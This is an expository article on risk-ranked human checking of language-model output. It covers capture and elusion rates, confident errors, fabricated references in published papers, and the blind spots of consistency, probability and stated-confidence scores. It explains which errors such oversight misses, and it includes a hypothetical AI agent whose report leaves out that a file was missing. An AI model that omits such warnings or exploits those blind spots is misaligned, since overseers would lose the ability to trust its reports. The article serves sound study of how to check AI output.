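# Confident errors and unknown unknowns missed by uncertainty-based triage

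## How risk-ranked checking works and what it leaves unchecked

Uncertainty-based triage is a way of checking an AI system's output when people cannot check all of it. Someone splits the output into small pieces, software estimates how likely each piece is to be wrong, and people check the pieces with the highest estimates, leaving the rest to go out unchecked. The method suits long documents written by large language models, because such a document can contain hundreds of factual claims and each may take some time to verify. Similar, older methods sort web pages, medical scans and the documents in lawsuits.

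Triage saves effort by not checking the answers that look least risky. But a system can be wrong even when it is highly confident, and those errors go unchecked. Whether triage is good enough for a given job therefore depends on how many such errors there are, and the checkers' records contain very little information about that.

### From segments to a checking queue

Triage divides a model's output into segments, which software ranks and people check. A segment may be a claim, a citation, a sentence or a step in a calculation. Each segment gets a risk score, which is any number used to predict whether the segment is wrong. The score might come from the probabilities the model gave to the words it wrote, from the model's own statement of how sure it is, or from a second program trained on past mistakes. The software sorts the segments by score, and the checkers work down from the riskiest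 until their time runs out, correcting the errors they find. The segments they don't reach are left unchecked.

In *Auditing the Judge*, Gulati and Wunder (2026) describe the same sequence for whole answers to mathematics problems: solve, score, select, intervene, release. They point out that with a fixed budget, only the order of the scores matters. Doubling every score, for example, would still send the same segments to the checkers.

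A team can also fix a threshold instead of a budget. Lonkar (2026), in *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition*, proposes this for invoices and bank statements. Software accepts every document whose confidence score reaches the threshold and sends the rest to a person. The workload then varies, and the actual values of the scores matter, not only their order. Lonkar also warns that the confidence score has to be valid for the unit being checked. A program can assign very high confidence to every digit in a bank statement and still put the amount in the wrong column.

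### A report with 1,000 claims

Suppose a report contains 1,000 claims, 100 of them false, and the checkers have time for 200. They check the 200 with the highest risk scores and find 60 false ones, assuming they recognise every false claim they check. A random 200 would contain about 20 false claims. Ranking triples the number they find, but leaves 40 false claims among the 800 unchecked.

| How the team picks its 200 claims | False claims checked | False claims unchecked | Capture rate | Elusion rate |
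|---|---|---|---|---|
| At random | about 20 | about 80 | 20% | 10% |
| By risk score | 60 | 40 | 60% | 5% |
| By a perfect score | 100 | 0 | 100% | 0% |

The capture rate is the share of all errors that lie in the segments sent for checking, here 60 out of 100. The elusion rate is the share of unchecked segments that are wrong, here 40 out of 800. Lawyers use the term "elusion rate" when software sorts the documents in a lawsuit. In Reveal's *Evaluate Classifier*, a guide to such software, it is the percentage of documents in a sample of those marked irrelevant that people read and find relevant. A US order of January 2023, described in a ruling on FindLaw, required the company Deal Genius to run this kind of test on documents that its searches had not picked out.

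Gulati and Wunder prove an identity that ties the two rates together. Write π for the share of all segments that are wrong, b for the share that the checkers examine and R for the capture rate. Then

elusion rate = π × (1 − R) / (1 − b)

For the report, this gives an elusion rate of 0.10 × 0.40 / 0.80 = 0.05. Once π and b are fixed, the capture rate determines the elusion rate, so reporting both adds no information. A low elusion rate can also be due more to the writer making few errors than to the ranking. If only 10 of the 1,000 claims were false, checking 200 at random would leave an elusion rate of about 1%.

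*When Rubrics Do Not Decide* (2026) reports similar figures from real data. A learned ranking sorted 26,710 language model judgments by risk, 487 of which were wrong. The riskiest 5% contained 38% of the errors, the riskiest 10% contained 59%, and the riskiest 20% contained 75%. Checking only the riskiest 20% would therefore miss a quarter of the errors, about 120, even though only about 0.6% of the roughly 21,400 unchecked judgments would be wrong (the elusion rate).

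Research papers more often report AUROC, the chance that a score ranks a random wrong item as riskier than a random right one; 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Gulati and Wunder show that the capture rate, averaged over every possible budget from checking nothing to checking everything, equals π/2 + (1 − π) × AUROC, where π is the share of items that are wrong. AUROC therefore gives every budget equal weight, even though a team that can check only a fifth of its claims doesn't benefit from how well the ranking performs at four fifths.

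In the 1,000-claim report, AUROC is only loosely linked to the number of false claims among the 200 that are checked. With 60 false claims in that group and 40 outside it, AUROC could be as high as 0.94 or as low as 0.51. It is 0.94 if the 60 rank first and the 40 come directly below the cutoff, and 0.51 if the 60 rank last among the checked claims and the 40 rank last in the whole list.

Gulati and Wunder found a milder case with Qwen2.5, a small open model, on school mathematics. They compared the model's own yes-or-no verdict on its answers with a probe, a small classifier trained on a model's internal activations to predict whether its output is correct. The verdict had an AUROC of 0.873 and the probe 0.858, a difference too small to distinguish from noise. But when 5% of the answers were checked, the probe caught 40% of the errors and the verdict caught 31%. Across all six of their combinations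 of model and test, checking 5% of the answers caught between 8% and 49% of the errors. The low figures are partly a mathematical limit, because when half the answers are wrong, checking 5% of them can catch at most about 10% of the errors.

### Known and unknown unknowns

The 40 false claims left in the report are confident errors, meaning wrong segments that the risk score in use rates as low risk. Whether a false claim counts as a confident error depends on the score and the cut-off. With a different score, or if the checkers reviewed 300 claims, some of the same 40 would no longer count.

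An error in a segment that the system marked as doubtful is a known unknown. *Identifying Unknown Unknowns in the Open World* (Lakkaraju, Kamar and colleagues, 2016) uses the term "unknown unknown" for a case where a model is highly confident and wrong. Its example is a classifier trained to tell dogs from cats on pictures of black dogs and of white and brown cats. The classifier labels a white dog "cat" with high confidence because colour alone was enough to separate the animals in its training pictures. Language models also make errors with high certainty.

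"Unknown unknown" can also mean, in a stronger sense, a kind of error that nobody had thought to check for. Both senses appear in *Beat the Machine* (2011) by Attenberg, Ipeirotis and Provost, which deals with software that keeps advertisements off hateful web pages. If the software confidently rates a page of familiar racist abuse as harmless, that error is an unknown unknown in the weaker sense. Hatred of dwarfs, which the paper reports as a real case, could be one in the stronger sense if the builders never considered that such pages exist. An error can fit one sense without fitting the other. Checkers who know about invented references can still miss one that has a low risk score, while a kind of mistake nobody foresaw may score high and be found early.

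### Expected errors and overconfidence

Some confident errors are expected even when the score is calibrated, meaning that its stated confidence matches how often claims are true. Among claims given 98% confidence, 2% should be false, and these go unchecked along with the true ones. Adding up the stated chance of error for all unchecked segments gives a forecast of how many errors remain among them.

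Suppose the stated chance of error averages 2% across the 800 unchecked claims. We would then expect 16 errors, but there are 40. The extra 24 come from overconfidence, which *Facility Locations Utility for Uncovering Classifier Overconfidence* (Maurer and Bennette, 2018) defines as the difference between a classifier's confidence and its actual rate of correct answers. Here the stated confidence is 98% and the actual rate is 95%, a difference of three percentage points, or 24 of the 800 claims.

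Maurer and Bennette think that a search for unknown unknowns should look for this excess. Earlier researchers had counted every misclassification above some confidence threshold, typically 0.65. But if the confidence values are accurate, 35% of the answers at a confidence of 0.65 should be wrong, so finding those errors reveals nothing new about the classifier. This objection is fair when the aim is to diagnose a classifier, but it matters less to someone who relies on the report, because an expected false claim misleads a reader as badly as an unexpected one.

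The 16 and the 24 are totals, so nobody can assign a particular false claim to either, but the split does matter for the remedy. If every stated risk in the report is too low by the same factor, correcting the scores leaves their order unchanged, so the same 800 claims go unchecked and the same 40 errors go out. Only the forecast improves, from 16 to 40. If the 24 are instead concentrated in one kind of claim, such as references to conference papers, corrected scores would move that kind up the queue and the checkers would catch some of them. The 16 will shrink only with a larger budget or a score that better distinguishes true claims from false ones.

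### What a good ranking saves

*Scaling large language model-assisted line-of-therapy adjudication* (Oni, Sengupta and colleagues, November 2026) shows triage at its best. The study used the treatment records of 136 patients with multiple myeloma, a blood cancer. Researchers who compare treatments need to know which "line" of therapy a patient was on, and the records seldom state it. The language model GPT-5-mini classified each change of drugs as the start of a new line or not. Of its 780 classifications, 56 differed from the clinicians'. A single wrong classification makes a patient's record wrong, so the share of wrong records was much higher, roughly three in ten.

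Oni and colleagues then simulated a review in rounds of seven patients, with several ways of choosing whom to review next. Their evidence-based ranking estimated the risk of each decision from earlier rulings in the same review, using how clinicians had ruled on similar drug changes and how often they had overturned the model. Residual error, the share of the whole cohort that was both unreviewed and wrong, fell to 5% after 63 patients (46%) with the evidence-based ranking, 84 (62%) with ranking by the model's stated confidence, and 112 (82%) with random order. Under every ranking, the model also received the clinicians' rulings as examples after each round, so the differences come from the choice of patients.

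The model's own confidence did worse because it hardly varied. GPT-5-mini rated its confidence 8 or higher out of 10 on 96% of its decisions, so a patient's place in the queue depended mostly on the length of their history. The clinicians' corrections showed that errors were more common in changes of treatment around a transplant, which made up 8.7% of the decisions but 34% of the errors.

The 5% in this study is a share of the whole cohort, so it is not an elusion rate. The six wrong records make up 4.4% of all 136 patients, but 8% of the 73 whom no clinician had reviewed. The corresponding figures in the 1,000-claim report are 4% and 5%. The higher rate applies to anyone picking an unreviewed patient from the finished data set.

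Oni and colleagues also tested the forecast of remaining errors, using the same sum that gave 16 above. In simulations on groups of 100 patients, the forecast from the evidence-based scores fell to 5% when clinicians had reviewed a median of 56% of the group. The true figure had reached 5% at 42%, so the forecast erred on the side of caution. The forecast from the model's stated confidence stayed above 5% until clinicians had reviewed 84%, which shows that miscalibration can also mean underconfidence. One likely reason is that the confidence for each patient was the product of the confidences for all that patient's decisions, so a few slightly doubtful decisions could give a patient a very low score.

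A risk score that sounds reasonable can be barely better than choosing answers to check at random. *Risk Is Not Review Value* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested rankings on 720 answers, half of them deliberately wrong, with only 144 (20%) to be checked. Ranking by consistency with the source documents left 60.5% of the wrong answers unchecked, close to the minimum of 60%, since 144 checks could catch at most 144 of the 360 wrong answers. Ranking by self-confidence left 79.3% unchecked, against 80% for a random draw. The errors were constructed, so these percentages should not be applied to ordinary work.

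### The missing evidence

Oni and colleagues could measure residual error only because clinicians had already ruled on all 136 patients for an earlier study. A team in ordinary use has no verdicts on the items it leaves unchecked. When the checkers of the 1,000-claim report finish, they have 200 verdicts, 60 of them "false", and can't tell from these whether the other 800 claims include 4, 40 or 140 false ones. If the team calculates its capture rate from its own log, it gets 60 out of 60. If it assumes that the unchecked claims are false as often as the checked ones, it expects another 240 errors, six times the actual 40. *Stopping Methods for Technology Assisted Reviews based on Point Processes* (2023) raises this objection to common ways of estimating how many relevant documents a search has yet to find. They assume that relevant documents are equally common among the checked and unchecked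 documents, but any reasonable ranking makes the two rates differ.

In medicine, this problem is called verification bias. Cronin and Vickers (2008) illustrate it in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* with an invented screening programme of 500 patients. Of the 100 with an abnormal scan, 75 have a biopsy, and 50 of those have cancer. Of the 400 with a normal scan, only 40 have a biopsy, and 5 of those have cancer. Among biopsied patients, the scan catches 50 of 55 cancers, or 91%. Scaling up to everyone in each group gives about 67 cancers among patients with abnormal scans and 50 among those with normal scans, which lowers the scan's sensitivity (the share of cancers it catches) to 57%. That estimate is shaky, because finding 4 cancers instead of 5 in the 40 biopsied patients with normal scans would raise it to 63%.

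Those doctors had 40 biopsies from the group with normal scans, but pure triage checks none of the segments it ranks as low-risk. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) gives a similar example from bail decisions. If a judge keeps a defendant in jail, nobody learns whether that person would have come back for trial. A risk score that learns from the checkers' corrections has the same gap in its training data, because the corrections come from segments that already ranked as risky.

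Some errors that risk-ranked checking misses come to light later. Attenberg and his co-authors note that a bank usually hears about a fraudulent card payment from the customer, whereas a firm that classifies a hateful page as harmless may never find out. Many false claims in a long report probably go unnoticed too, since a reader who could spot them would hardly need the report. To learn how many there are, someone also has to check claims with low risk scores, for instance a random sample.

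## Kinds of confident error and how common they are

Errors get low risk scores for several reasons. A model may have learned something false from its training text, or it may give a wrong answer to a question it usually gets right. It may also guess when it has no relevant information, for example by making up a reference. Sometimes an output leaves out a fact that the reader needed, so there is no segment to score. Researchers have measured some of these errors much more thoroughly than others. The percentages they report are also shares of different totals, such as all wrong answers or all published papers, so nobody can add them into an overall rate.

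### Misconceptions learned from training text

Language models learn from text that contains mistakes. If a false statement is common in that text, a model can learn it the same way it learns a true one. For example, a model that has learned the false claim that the Great Wall of China is visible from the Moon may give it a high probability and repeat it every time someone asks, because nothing in the training text made it look doubtful.

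Other repeated mistakes are much more obscure. *GhostCite* (Xu, Qiu and colleagues, 2026), a study of false references in research papers, found 16 papers that gave the wrong title for AugMix, a 2020 paper on making image classifiers more robust. The mistake may have started at OpenReview, a website that hosts conference papers, where the "cite" button returned the wrong title. Google Scholar counts 220 citations of the wrong version. *GhostCite* didn't test whether language models repeat the mistake, but the wrong title would appear many times in the training data of a model trained on those papers.

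Later training can remove some misconceptions. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) cites evidence that training on human feedback reduces conspiracy theories and common misconceptions. Feedback probably helps most with well-known mistakes, since people have to notice a mistake before they can mark it as wrong.

### Slips on facts the model knows

A model can also be confidently wrong about something it normally gets right. *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* (Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues, 2025) studied these errors in open models of 7 to 27 billion parameters from the Mistral, Llama and Gemma families, using short factual questions from the public datasets TriviaQA and Natural Questions.

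To test each model's knowledge, the researchers first had it answer each question six times, once by always choosing the most probable next word and five times with some randomness. They kept the questions that the model consistently got right, counting an answer as correct only if it matched the expected answer exactly.

They then put the same questions in two different settings. In one, a child asks for help with the tricky parts of a big school project. The other describes two students, Alice and Bob, who only need to pass a hard test, and contains a few deliberate spelling mistakes. Neither version asks for a wrong answer, and both include a worked example to guide the model towards a correct one. Even so, the models now got some of the questions wrong.

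For each wrong answer, Simhi and colleagues measured the model's certainty in three ways:

- the probability that the model gave to the first word (or part of a word) of its answer
- the gap between that probability and the probability of the runner-up
- semantic entropy, which groups repeated answers by meaning and measures how widely they spread over the groups

For each measure, the threshold separating certain answers from uncertain ones was the value that minimised the number of wrong answers above it plus the number of right answers below it. It was calculated on equal numbers of right and wrong answers. The natural mix contains far fewer wrong answers, so using it would have lowered the threshold and made more of the errors count as confident.

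Between 10% and 40% of the models' errors on known facts were above the confidence threshold. These percentages are shares of those errors, not of all questions. Training a model to follow instructions seemed to make its confidence less informative. The base Mistral model gave about a fifth of its errors a probability of at least 0.5, while the instruction-trained version gave about a fifth of its errors a probability of at least 0.9. The 27-billion-parameter Gemma model was about as certain of its errors as the 9-billion-parameter one, or slightly more so.

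Some errors will have high certainty by chance. If chance were the only cause, the confident errors should change between the child's project and Alice and Bob's test. Simhi and colleagues measured the overlap by dividing the number of questions that produced a confident error in both settings by the number that did so in at least one. For Llama on TriviaQA, with certainty measured by probability, the overlap was 27%, compared with an average of 4% for same-sized random subsets of the errors. Confident errors overlapped more than random subsets for every model, question set and measure, but the difference was sometimes small, as with Llama on Natural Questions with semantic entropy, where the overlaps were 7% and 3%.

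Certain questions trigger confident errors repeatedly, but the test doesn't show why. A faulty answer key could produce the same pattern, because a correct answer missing from the key would look like a confident error in both settings. The researchers tried to prevent this by discarding answers marked wrong that resembled the right one, such as synonyms. This removed 10% to 45% of the apparent errors, but some mislabelled answers may have remained.

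*HACK* (Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up from the same group, sorted errors by whether the model had the correct answer stored and whether it was certain. To test the sorting by knowledge, the researchers changed the model's internal activations to steer it towards correct answers, which should help only if the fact is stored. Steering reduced errors on known facts by up to 22% and errors on unknown facts by less than 8%. The share of confident errors on known facts was 9% to 43%, close to the earlier range. This agreement is reassuring but not surprising, since the follow-up used the same two question collections and three of the same models. Neither study shows how often today's much larger models make such errors in long documents.

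### Guesses that look like knowledge

Some questions have no answer, such as why someone won a prize they never won. Others have an answer that the model has no way to determine. Adam Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3, a large open model, for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts, it gave three different wrong dates. They also asked three popular chatbots for the title of Kalai's dissertation and got three different wrong titles.

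Their explanation starts with the first stage of training, in which a model learns to produce text that resembles its training text. Spelling follows patterns that a model can learn, but a person's name doesn't predict their birthday, and only one of 365 dates is right. Kalai and colleagues prove that a model's rate of producing errors is at least roughly twice its rate of misjudging whether a statement is valid, when half the statements it judges are valid and half are random errors. This implies, for example, that if a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, a model fresh from this stage should get at least about a fifth of birthdays wrong, even if the training text contains no mistakes.

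Later training could teach the model to admit it doesn't know, but the usual tests discourage this. They give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or for "I don't know". A guess with a 10% chance of being right therefore earns 0.1 points on average, while "I don't know" earns nothing. Kalai and colleagues found that nine of the ten popular tests they examined gave no credit for "I don't know".

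They propose deducting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer, where t is a confidence level stated in the question. An answer with probability p of being right then earns, on average,

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

which is above zero only when p is greater than t. If t is 0.9, a wrong answer costs nine points, and a guess with an 80% chance of being right loses one point on average. A model trained on such tests would do best by staying silent unless it was at least 90% sure.

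This theory explains why models state guesses as if they were facts. Whether a guess counts as a confident error depends on the risk score. A score that compares repeated answers would flag DeepSeek's three dates as risky, but one based on the wording of a single answer could easily miss the problem. Wrong answers can also be fairly stable. When Kalai and colleagues asked the same model how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", it answered 2 or 3 in all ten trials, although there is only one.

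### Fabricated references

References are easy to imitate. They have a fixed format, and a model that has learned a field's usual authors, journals and vocabulary can combine them into a reference to a paper that doesn't exist. Researchers have measured made-up references better than any other kind of confident error, because they can usually check whether a paper exists.

Xu and colleagues asked 13 models to list 10, 20 or 30 references at a time in each of 40 areas of computer science. Half of the roughly 332,000 references matched no paper that their software could find, and a manual check of 400 of these confirmed that 392 had no match. The share of invented references ranged from 14% for a DeepSeek model to 95% for Tencent's Hunyuan, with OpenAI's GPT-5 at 51%. The share also rose with the claimed publication date, from 28% of references dated 2000 to 99% of those dated 2025.

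These rates probably overstate what a careful writer would see. The prompts required a fixed number of references, so a model had to keep producing them even after it had listed every paper it could recall. Turning on web search made no consistent difference, but Xu and colleagues did so through a third-party interface that may not have activated the models' full search tools. The results also cover no model newer than September 2025.

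Published papers show which invented references got past the authors and reviewers, not how often models invent them. Authors may delete many invented references before submission, and many references in a paper never came from a model.

Five audits from 2026 searched published papers or preprints, which authors post online before peer review. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) covered four large archives. An audit in the medical journal *The Lancet* by Maxim Topaz of Columbia University and colleagues covered biomedical papers, as CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* (2026) describes. The other three audits looked at conference papers. *HalluCitation Matters* (Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe, 2026) covered computational linguistics conferences, Xu and colleagues covered AI and computer security conferences,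 and *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* (Ansari, 2026) covered NeurIPS, a leading AI conference.

| Audit | Material | Invented or otherwise false references |
|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues | 111 million references in 2.5 million papers | In August 2025, 0.21% to 1.91% of references, depending on the archive |
| Topaz and colleagues, in CIDRAP | 97.1 million references in 2.5 million biomedical papers | One paper in 2,828 in 2023, one in 458 in 2025, one in 277 in early 2026 |
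| Sakai and colleagues | 17,842 conference papers | 20 papers (0.28%) in 2024, 275 papers (2.59%) in 2025 |
| Xu and colleagues | 56,381 conference papers | 0.89% of papers a year on average in 2020–2024, 1.61% in 2025 |
| Ansari | 4,841 papers from NeurIPS 2025 | 100 references in 53 papers (about 1%) |

Zhao and colleagues estimate how many references are invented, without identifying individual ones. Their software looks up every title in two large databases, filters out sources that aren't academic works, and searches Google Scholar for the titles still missing. Some real references always fail to match, for instance because the source is obscure or the software misread the title. The share of references that fail to match was stable until late 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and then rose sharply. The researchers count only the increase above the earlier level as invented. For example,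 if 1% of references failed to match before 2023 and 1.4% failed later, they would estimate that 0.4% were invented. By extending the trend to the end of 2025, they estimated that the four archives had 146,932 invented references for that year.

Subtracting the earlier level removes the software's ordinary mistakes if their rate stays the same. But the method also counts references that became harder to match after 2022 for other reasons. Zhao and colleagues found more unmatched references in research areas where more of the writing resembled AI text (a correlation of 0.44), which supports their explanation but doesn't rule out others.

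The biomedical audit used software to compare each reference with the record its identifier pointed to in PubMed, a database of medical papers. If the details didn't match, the software searched four databases for the title and counted the reference as fabricated if none of them had it. Of the references it called fabricated, 91% really were. According to Practical Neurology, the audit didn't estimate how many fabricated references it missed. It also left out the references without a PubMed identifier, about 23% of the total, and invented references seem more likely than real ones to lack an identifier.

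These two audits disagree widely about how common fabricated references are. Topaz and colleagues found that one biomedical paper in 458 had a fabricated reference in 2025. With about 1.4 fabricated references per affected paper and an average of 39 checked references per paper, that is roughly 0.01% of references. Zhao and colleagues put the rate at 0.27% in August 2025 for PubMed Central, the archive that Topaz and colleagues also used. Both audits found a steep rise from 2024, so the trend is much more certain than the rate.

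The studies by Sakai and colleagues and by Xu and colleagues both used a form of triage themselves. Software looked for each title in databases, and people then checked only the references without a close match. Sakai and colleagues describe their count as a lower bound, partly because they considered only references that mentioned certain conferences or the preprint site arXiv. Xu and colleagues also checked 400 references that had passed the software, and all were valid. But a sample of 400 would probably contain no false references even if one in a thousand were false. At that rate, the 2.2 million references in their audit would include about 2,200 false ones, three times the 739 they found.

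Not all of those 739 references came from language models. Xu and colleagues also found false references in papers from 2020 to 2022, and 136 of the 739 cited real papers but gave the wrong details. Sakai and colleagues point out that an invented reference may also have reached an author through a reference manager or someone else's bibliography.

### Why reviewers missed them

Three to five experts reviewed each NeurIPS paper, and none of the 100 invented references stopped a paper from being published. Zhao and colleagues estimate that 78.8% of the non-existent references submitted to arXiv passed its moderators. Of the invented references in 2,241 biology preprints that later appeared in journals, 85.3% remained in the published versions.

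One explanation is that the references look right. Ansari sorted the 100 NeurIPS references by their most obvious fault. In 66, every detail was false, and another 27 mixed real and invented details. Four had a working arXiv number that led to a different paper, and many of the others had this fault too. A reviewer who clicked such a link would have found a real paper and might have looked no further. CIDRAP reports that one paper in the biomedical audit, on a bladder operation, had 30 references that the software could check, and 60% of them were invented. The invented references fitted the paper's narrow topic and named real urologists as authors.

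Among affected papers, 91% in biomedicine and 92% at NeurIPS contained only one or two invented references. A reviewer might therefore have to find a single invented reference in a list of 40. Sakai and colleagues argue that only someone who knows the cited work well is likely to notice, and that finding such references outside one's own speciality is nearly impossible in the time allowed for review.

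But many reviewers don't seem to read the reference list closely. Two of the NeurIPS references had obvious gaps, and one of them listed its author as "Firstname Lastname". In a survey by Xu and colleagues, 77% of reviewers said they didn't check references thoroughly, and 80% had never suspected a fake one. Only 30 reviewers answered, so the percentages are rough, but they suggest that plausibility only partly explains why reviewers miss fake references. We can't tell from Ansari's list how much it explains, because the list contains no references that reviewers caught, and those may have looked just as plausible. The list also came from GPTZero, a company that sells software for finding such references, and Ansari did all the sorting alone.

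Looking a reference up works better than reading it because the result doesn't depend on how plausible the reference sounds. Both Sakai and colleagues and Xu and colleagues compared each title with the closest title in their databases, using

similarity = 1 − (number of single-character changes) / (length of the longer title)

and treated a score below about 0.9 as suspicious. For a title of 60 characters, this allows about six changes. In Xu and colleagues' data, only 0.4% of the references from published papers scored 0.9 or lower, compared with 50.3% of the references that the 13 models produced.

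A low score still needs a human check. Xu and colleagues used software to narrow 2.2 million references to 2,530 suspicious ones, which 16 assistants took about a month to check. Of these, 1,301 turned out to be real papers and 490 were websites or other non-academic sources. Most of the flagged references were therefore false alarms, but checking all 2.2 million by hand would have been impractical.

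The look-up also has to compare all the details, because a link can work and still be wrong, as with the four mismatched arXiv numbers, and a matching title can come with the wrong authors. Even a perfect match proves only that the paper exists. The paper may not support the claim that cites it, a problem that Zhao and colleagues consider more common than invented references and harder to detect.

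### Whether a model's own uncertainty reveals an invented reference

If a model's own uncertainty revealed its inventions, checkers could find them without a database. The evidence on this is mixed.

The encouraging results come from asking models about a reference's details. In *Do Language Models Know When They're Hallucinating References?*, Agrawal (2023) reasoned that a model citing a real paper should also be able to say who wrote it, and so asked models several times who wrote the references they had produced. The models often gave different answers for invented references, but often named the correct authors for real ones. According to *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026), 47% of the computer science titles from GPT-4 in these experiments were invented, as were 77% of those from the small model Llama 2 7B.

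Xu and colleagues found a similar difference when they sent the same request for references several times and measured how many of the references repeated a title the model had already given. For GPT-5, 51% of the real references and 4% of the invented ones were repeats. For DeepSeek, the figures were 58% and 23%. Repetition is weak evidence of whether a single reference is real, since a real but little-known paper may turn up only once.

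Asking a model directly whether a reference is real gave much worse results. Xu and colleagues showed each of the 13 models 100 references from their audit, half of them false. On average the models judged only 38% correctly, while random guessing would get about 50%. The best model, Baidu's ERNIE, reached 56% by calling almost everything false, including 44 of the 50 real references. The false references had already got past authors and reviewers, so they were probably harder to spot than ones a model had just invented. That doesn't explain why most of the models did worse than chance, which may partly reflect something unusual in how the references were selected or the test was set up.

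These experiments suggest that asking a model about details is more useful than asking it for a verdict. But that advantage could disappear if the invention is in the model's training text. Ansari found that one of the invented NeurIPS references also appeared in an early version of another paper, whose authors later corrected it. Ansari suggests that a language model learned the false reference from that paper, but the two groups of authors might instead have got it from the same model. If a model did learn it, the invention has become a misconception like the wrong AugMix title, and the model could give the same false details every time.

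Invented references that appear in many papers can also weaken database checks. Zhao and colleagues found a growing number of titles in Google Scholar that match no real publication and are listed only because other papers cite them. Their audit accepts a title if Google Scholar shows consistent evidence that several papers cite it, so an invented reference would count as real if enough authors copied it.

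### Omissions

Triage can rank only what an output contains, so it can't flag an omission. Suppose an AI agent reports that it has updated a company's sales figures but doesn't mention that the file for March was missing. Every sentence in the report may be true, so people could check them all without finding an error. The omission would not affect the capture rate, because that rate counts only wrong segments.

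Tests that deduct points for false statements but not for missing ones may encourage omissions, because a model can raise its score by dropping every sentence that might be wrong. Readers would often want such omissions. Kalai and colleagues list leaving out details among the ways to express uncertainty, and "sometime in autumn" is better than a wrong date. But an omission is harmful when the missing sentence is a warning that the work is incomplete.

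To find an omission, a checker needs something to compare the output with, such as a log of the agent's actions or a list of points the report should cover. A team can also require the agent to answer a fixed question in every report, for instance which files it couldn't open. The answer becomes a segment that software can rank and people can check. This helps only with omissions the team foresaw. An omission nobody thought to ask about is an unknown unknown in the stronger sense, and it won't appear in the checking queue.

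## What each kind of risk score cannot see

A risk score can come from a model's repeated answers, the probabilities it assigns to its words, its stated confidence or a second model's verdict. Each kind of score is low for different errors.

### Consistency scores

A consistency score measures how much a model's answers vary when someone asks it the same question repeatedly. Language models choose each word partly at random, so a guess often changes from one answer to the next, as DeepSeek's guesses at Kalai's birthday did. Comparing exact wording would cause many false alarms, because "Paris" and "It's Paris" would count as different answers. *Semantic Uncertainty* (Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar, 2023) introduced semantic entropy, which groups repeated answers by meaning and measures how spread out they are across the groups. Two answers belong to the same group if each implies the other.

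The formula for the spread is

semantic entropy = −Σ p × ln p

where p is the probability of a group and the sum runs over all groups. If the model's word probabilities aren't available, p can be the group's share of the sampled answers.

Suppose a model answers a question ten times and gives the same wrong date every time. There is one group with p = 1, so the entropy is −1 × ln 1 = 0. If five answers give one date, three give another and two give a third, the entropy is

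−(0.5 × ln 0.5 + 0.3 × ln 0.3 + 0.2 × ln 0.2) ≈ 0.35 + 0.36 + 0.32 = 1.03

Ten different dates would give the maximum entropy, ln 10 ≈ 2.30. Ten identical dates would give 0 whether the date was right or wrong, because the formula doesn't use the true date. A repeated mistake therefore ends up at the bottom of the checking queue, along with repeated correct answers.

Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, tested the score on 30 combinations of open models and question sets. The average AUROC was 0.790, compared with 0.691 for an entropy that ignored meaning. They designed the score to detect answers that are wrong and arbitrary, meaning that a new random seed can change them. For example, when asked for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib, a model sometimes named the right protein variant and sometimes a different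 one. They say the method doesn't help with consistent errors, such as misconceptions learned from training text. Their tests included such errors anyway, which probably lowered the average.

A long document needs an extra step, because a model that rewrites a biography may mention different facts each time. Farquhar and colleagues took 150 claims from biographies by GPT-4 and, for each claim, had a model write questions that the claim would answer. GPT-4 answered each question three times, and they calculated the entropy of those answers together with the original claim. With this method, a report with 1,000 claims would need at least 3,000 extra answers.

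In *The Detectability Gap*, Pranav Darshan, Pranav A and colleagues (2026) measured how much worse consistency scores do on repeated errors. They asked four small open models factual questions three times each and looked at the questions a model never got right. They counted an error as repeated if at least two of the three answers agreed, and as varying if all three differed. In one repeated error, a model answered "baseball" all three times when asked which sport Masahito Noto plays, but the correct answer is football. A score based on disagreement had an AUROC of 0.34 to 0.55 for repeated errors and 0.80 to 0.96 for varying ones.

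This gap is partly circular, as Darshan and colleagues point out, because they used agreement both to form the groups and to score the answers. When they kept the groups but scored differences in the wording or meaning of whole responses, the gap shrank to between 0.08 and 0.29. Those scores still compare repeated answers, so some circularity remains. Their strictest test, possible for only two of the models, used just the record of how a model had built up a single answer. Repeated errors were still harder to detect in all six comparisons, clearly in four, but the AUROC for them was now between 0.60 and 0.79, so they were partly detectable.

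A single AUROC hides the difference between the AUROCs for repeated errors and other errors, because it averages the two, weighted by each group's share of the errors. On one set of trivia questions, 77% of the errors by a model called LLaDA were repeated, so the overall AUROC is 0.77 × 0.51 + 0.23 × 0.96 ≈ 0.61. Only 30% of the errors by another model, Dream, were repeated, so the overall AUROC is 0.30 × 0.51 + 0.70 × 0.88 ≈ 0.77. A team that changes its model may therefore find that the same consistency score works much better or worse than before.

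### Token-probability scores

A token-probability score needs only the original answer. Software combines the probabilities of the answer's words into one number, and the method it uses can greatly affect the result. Suppose an answer has ten words, nine with a probability of 0.99 and one, a wrong year, with 0.2. The geometric mean is 0.84, which looks fairly safe, while the lowest value is 0.2 and points to the mistake. The product is 0.18, but a product shrinks with every extra word, so it makes long answers look riskier than short ones.

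None of these calculations helps if the wrong year also has a probability of 0.99. Simhi and colleagues found many such errors, even on facts that the models usually got right. Darshan and colleagues found that LLaDA's average confidence on trivia questions was 0.951 for right answers and 0.950 for wrong ones. The AUROC for telling them apart by confidence was 0.502, about the same as chance.

Token-probability scores can also waste checks on true claims. If a model could phrase a fact in twenty ways, each phrasing may have a low probability even when the fact is not in doubt. Semantic entropy avoids this by adding up the probabilities of answers with the same meaning.

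### Stated confidence

The easiest way to get a risk score is to ask the model for its confidence as a percentage. Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, did this with about 9,300 factual questions and found that models from several families consistently reported high confidence in wrong answers. When a model declined to answer, the reported confidence was almost always near zero, so it added little to the refusal.

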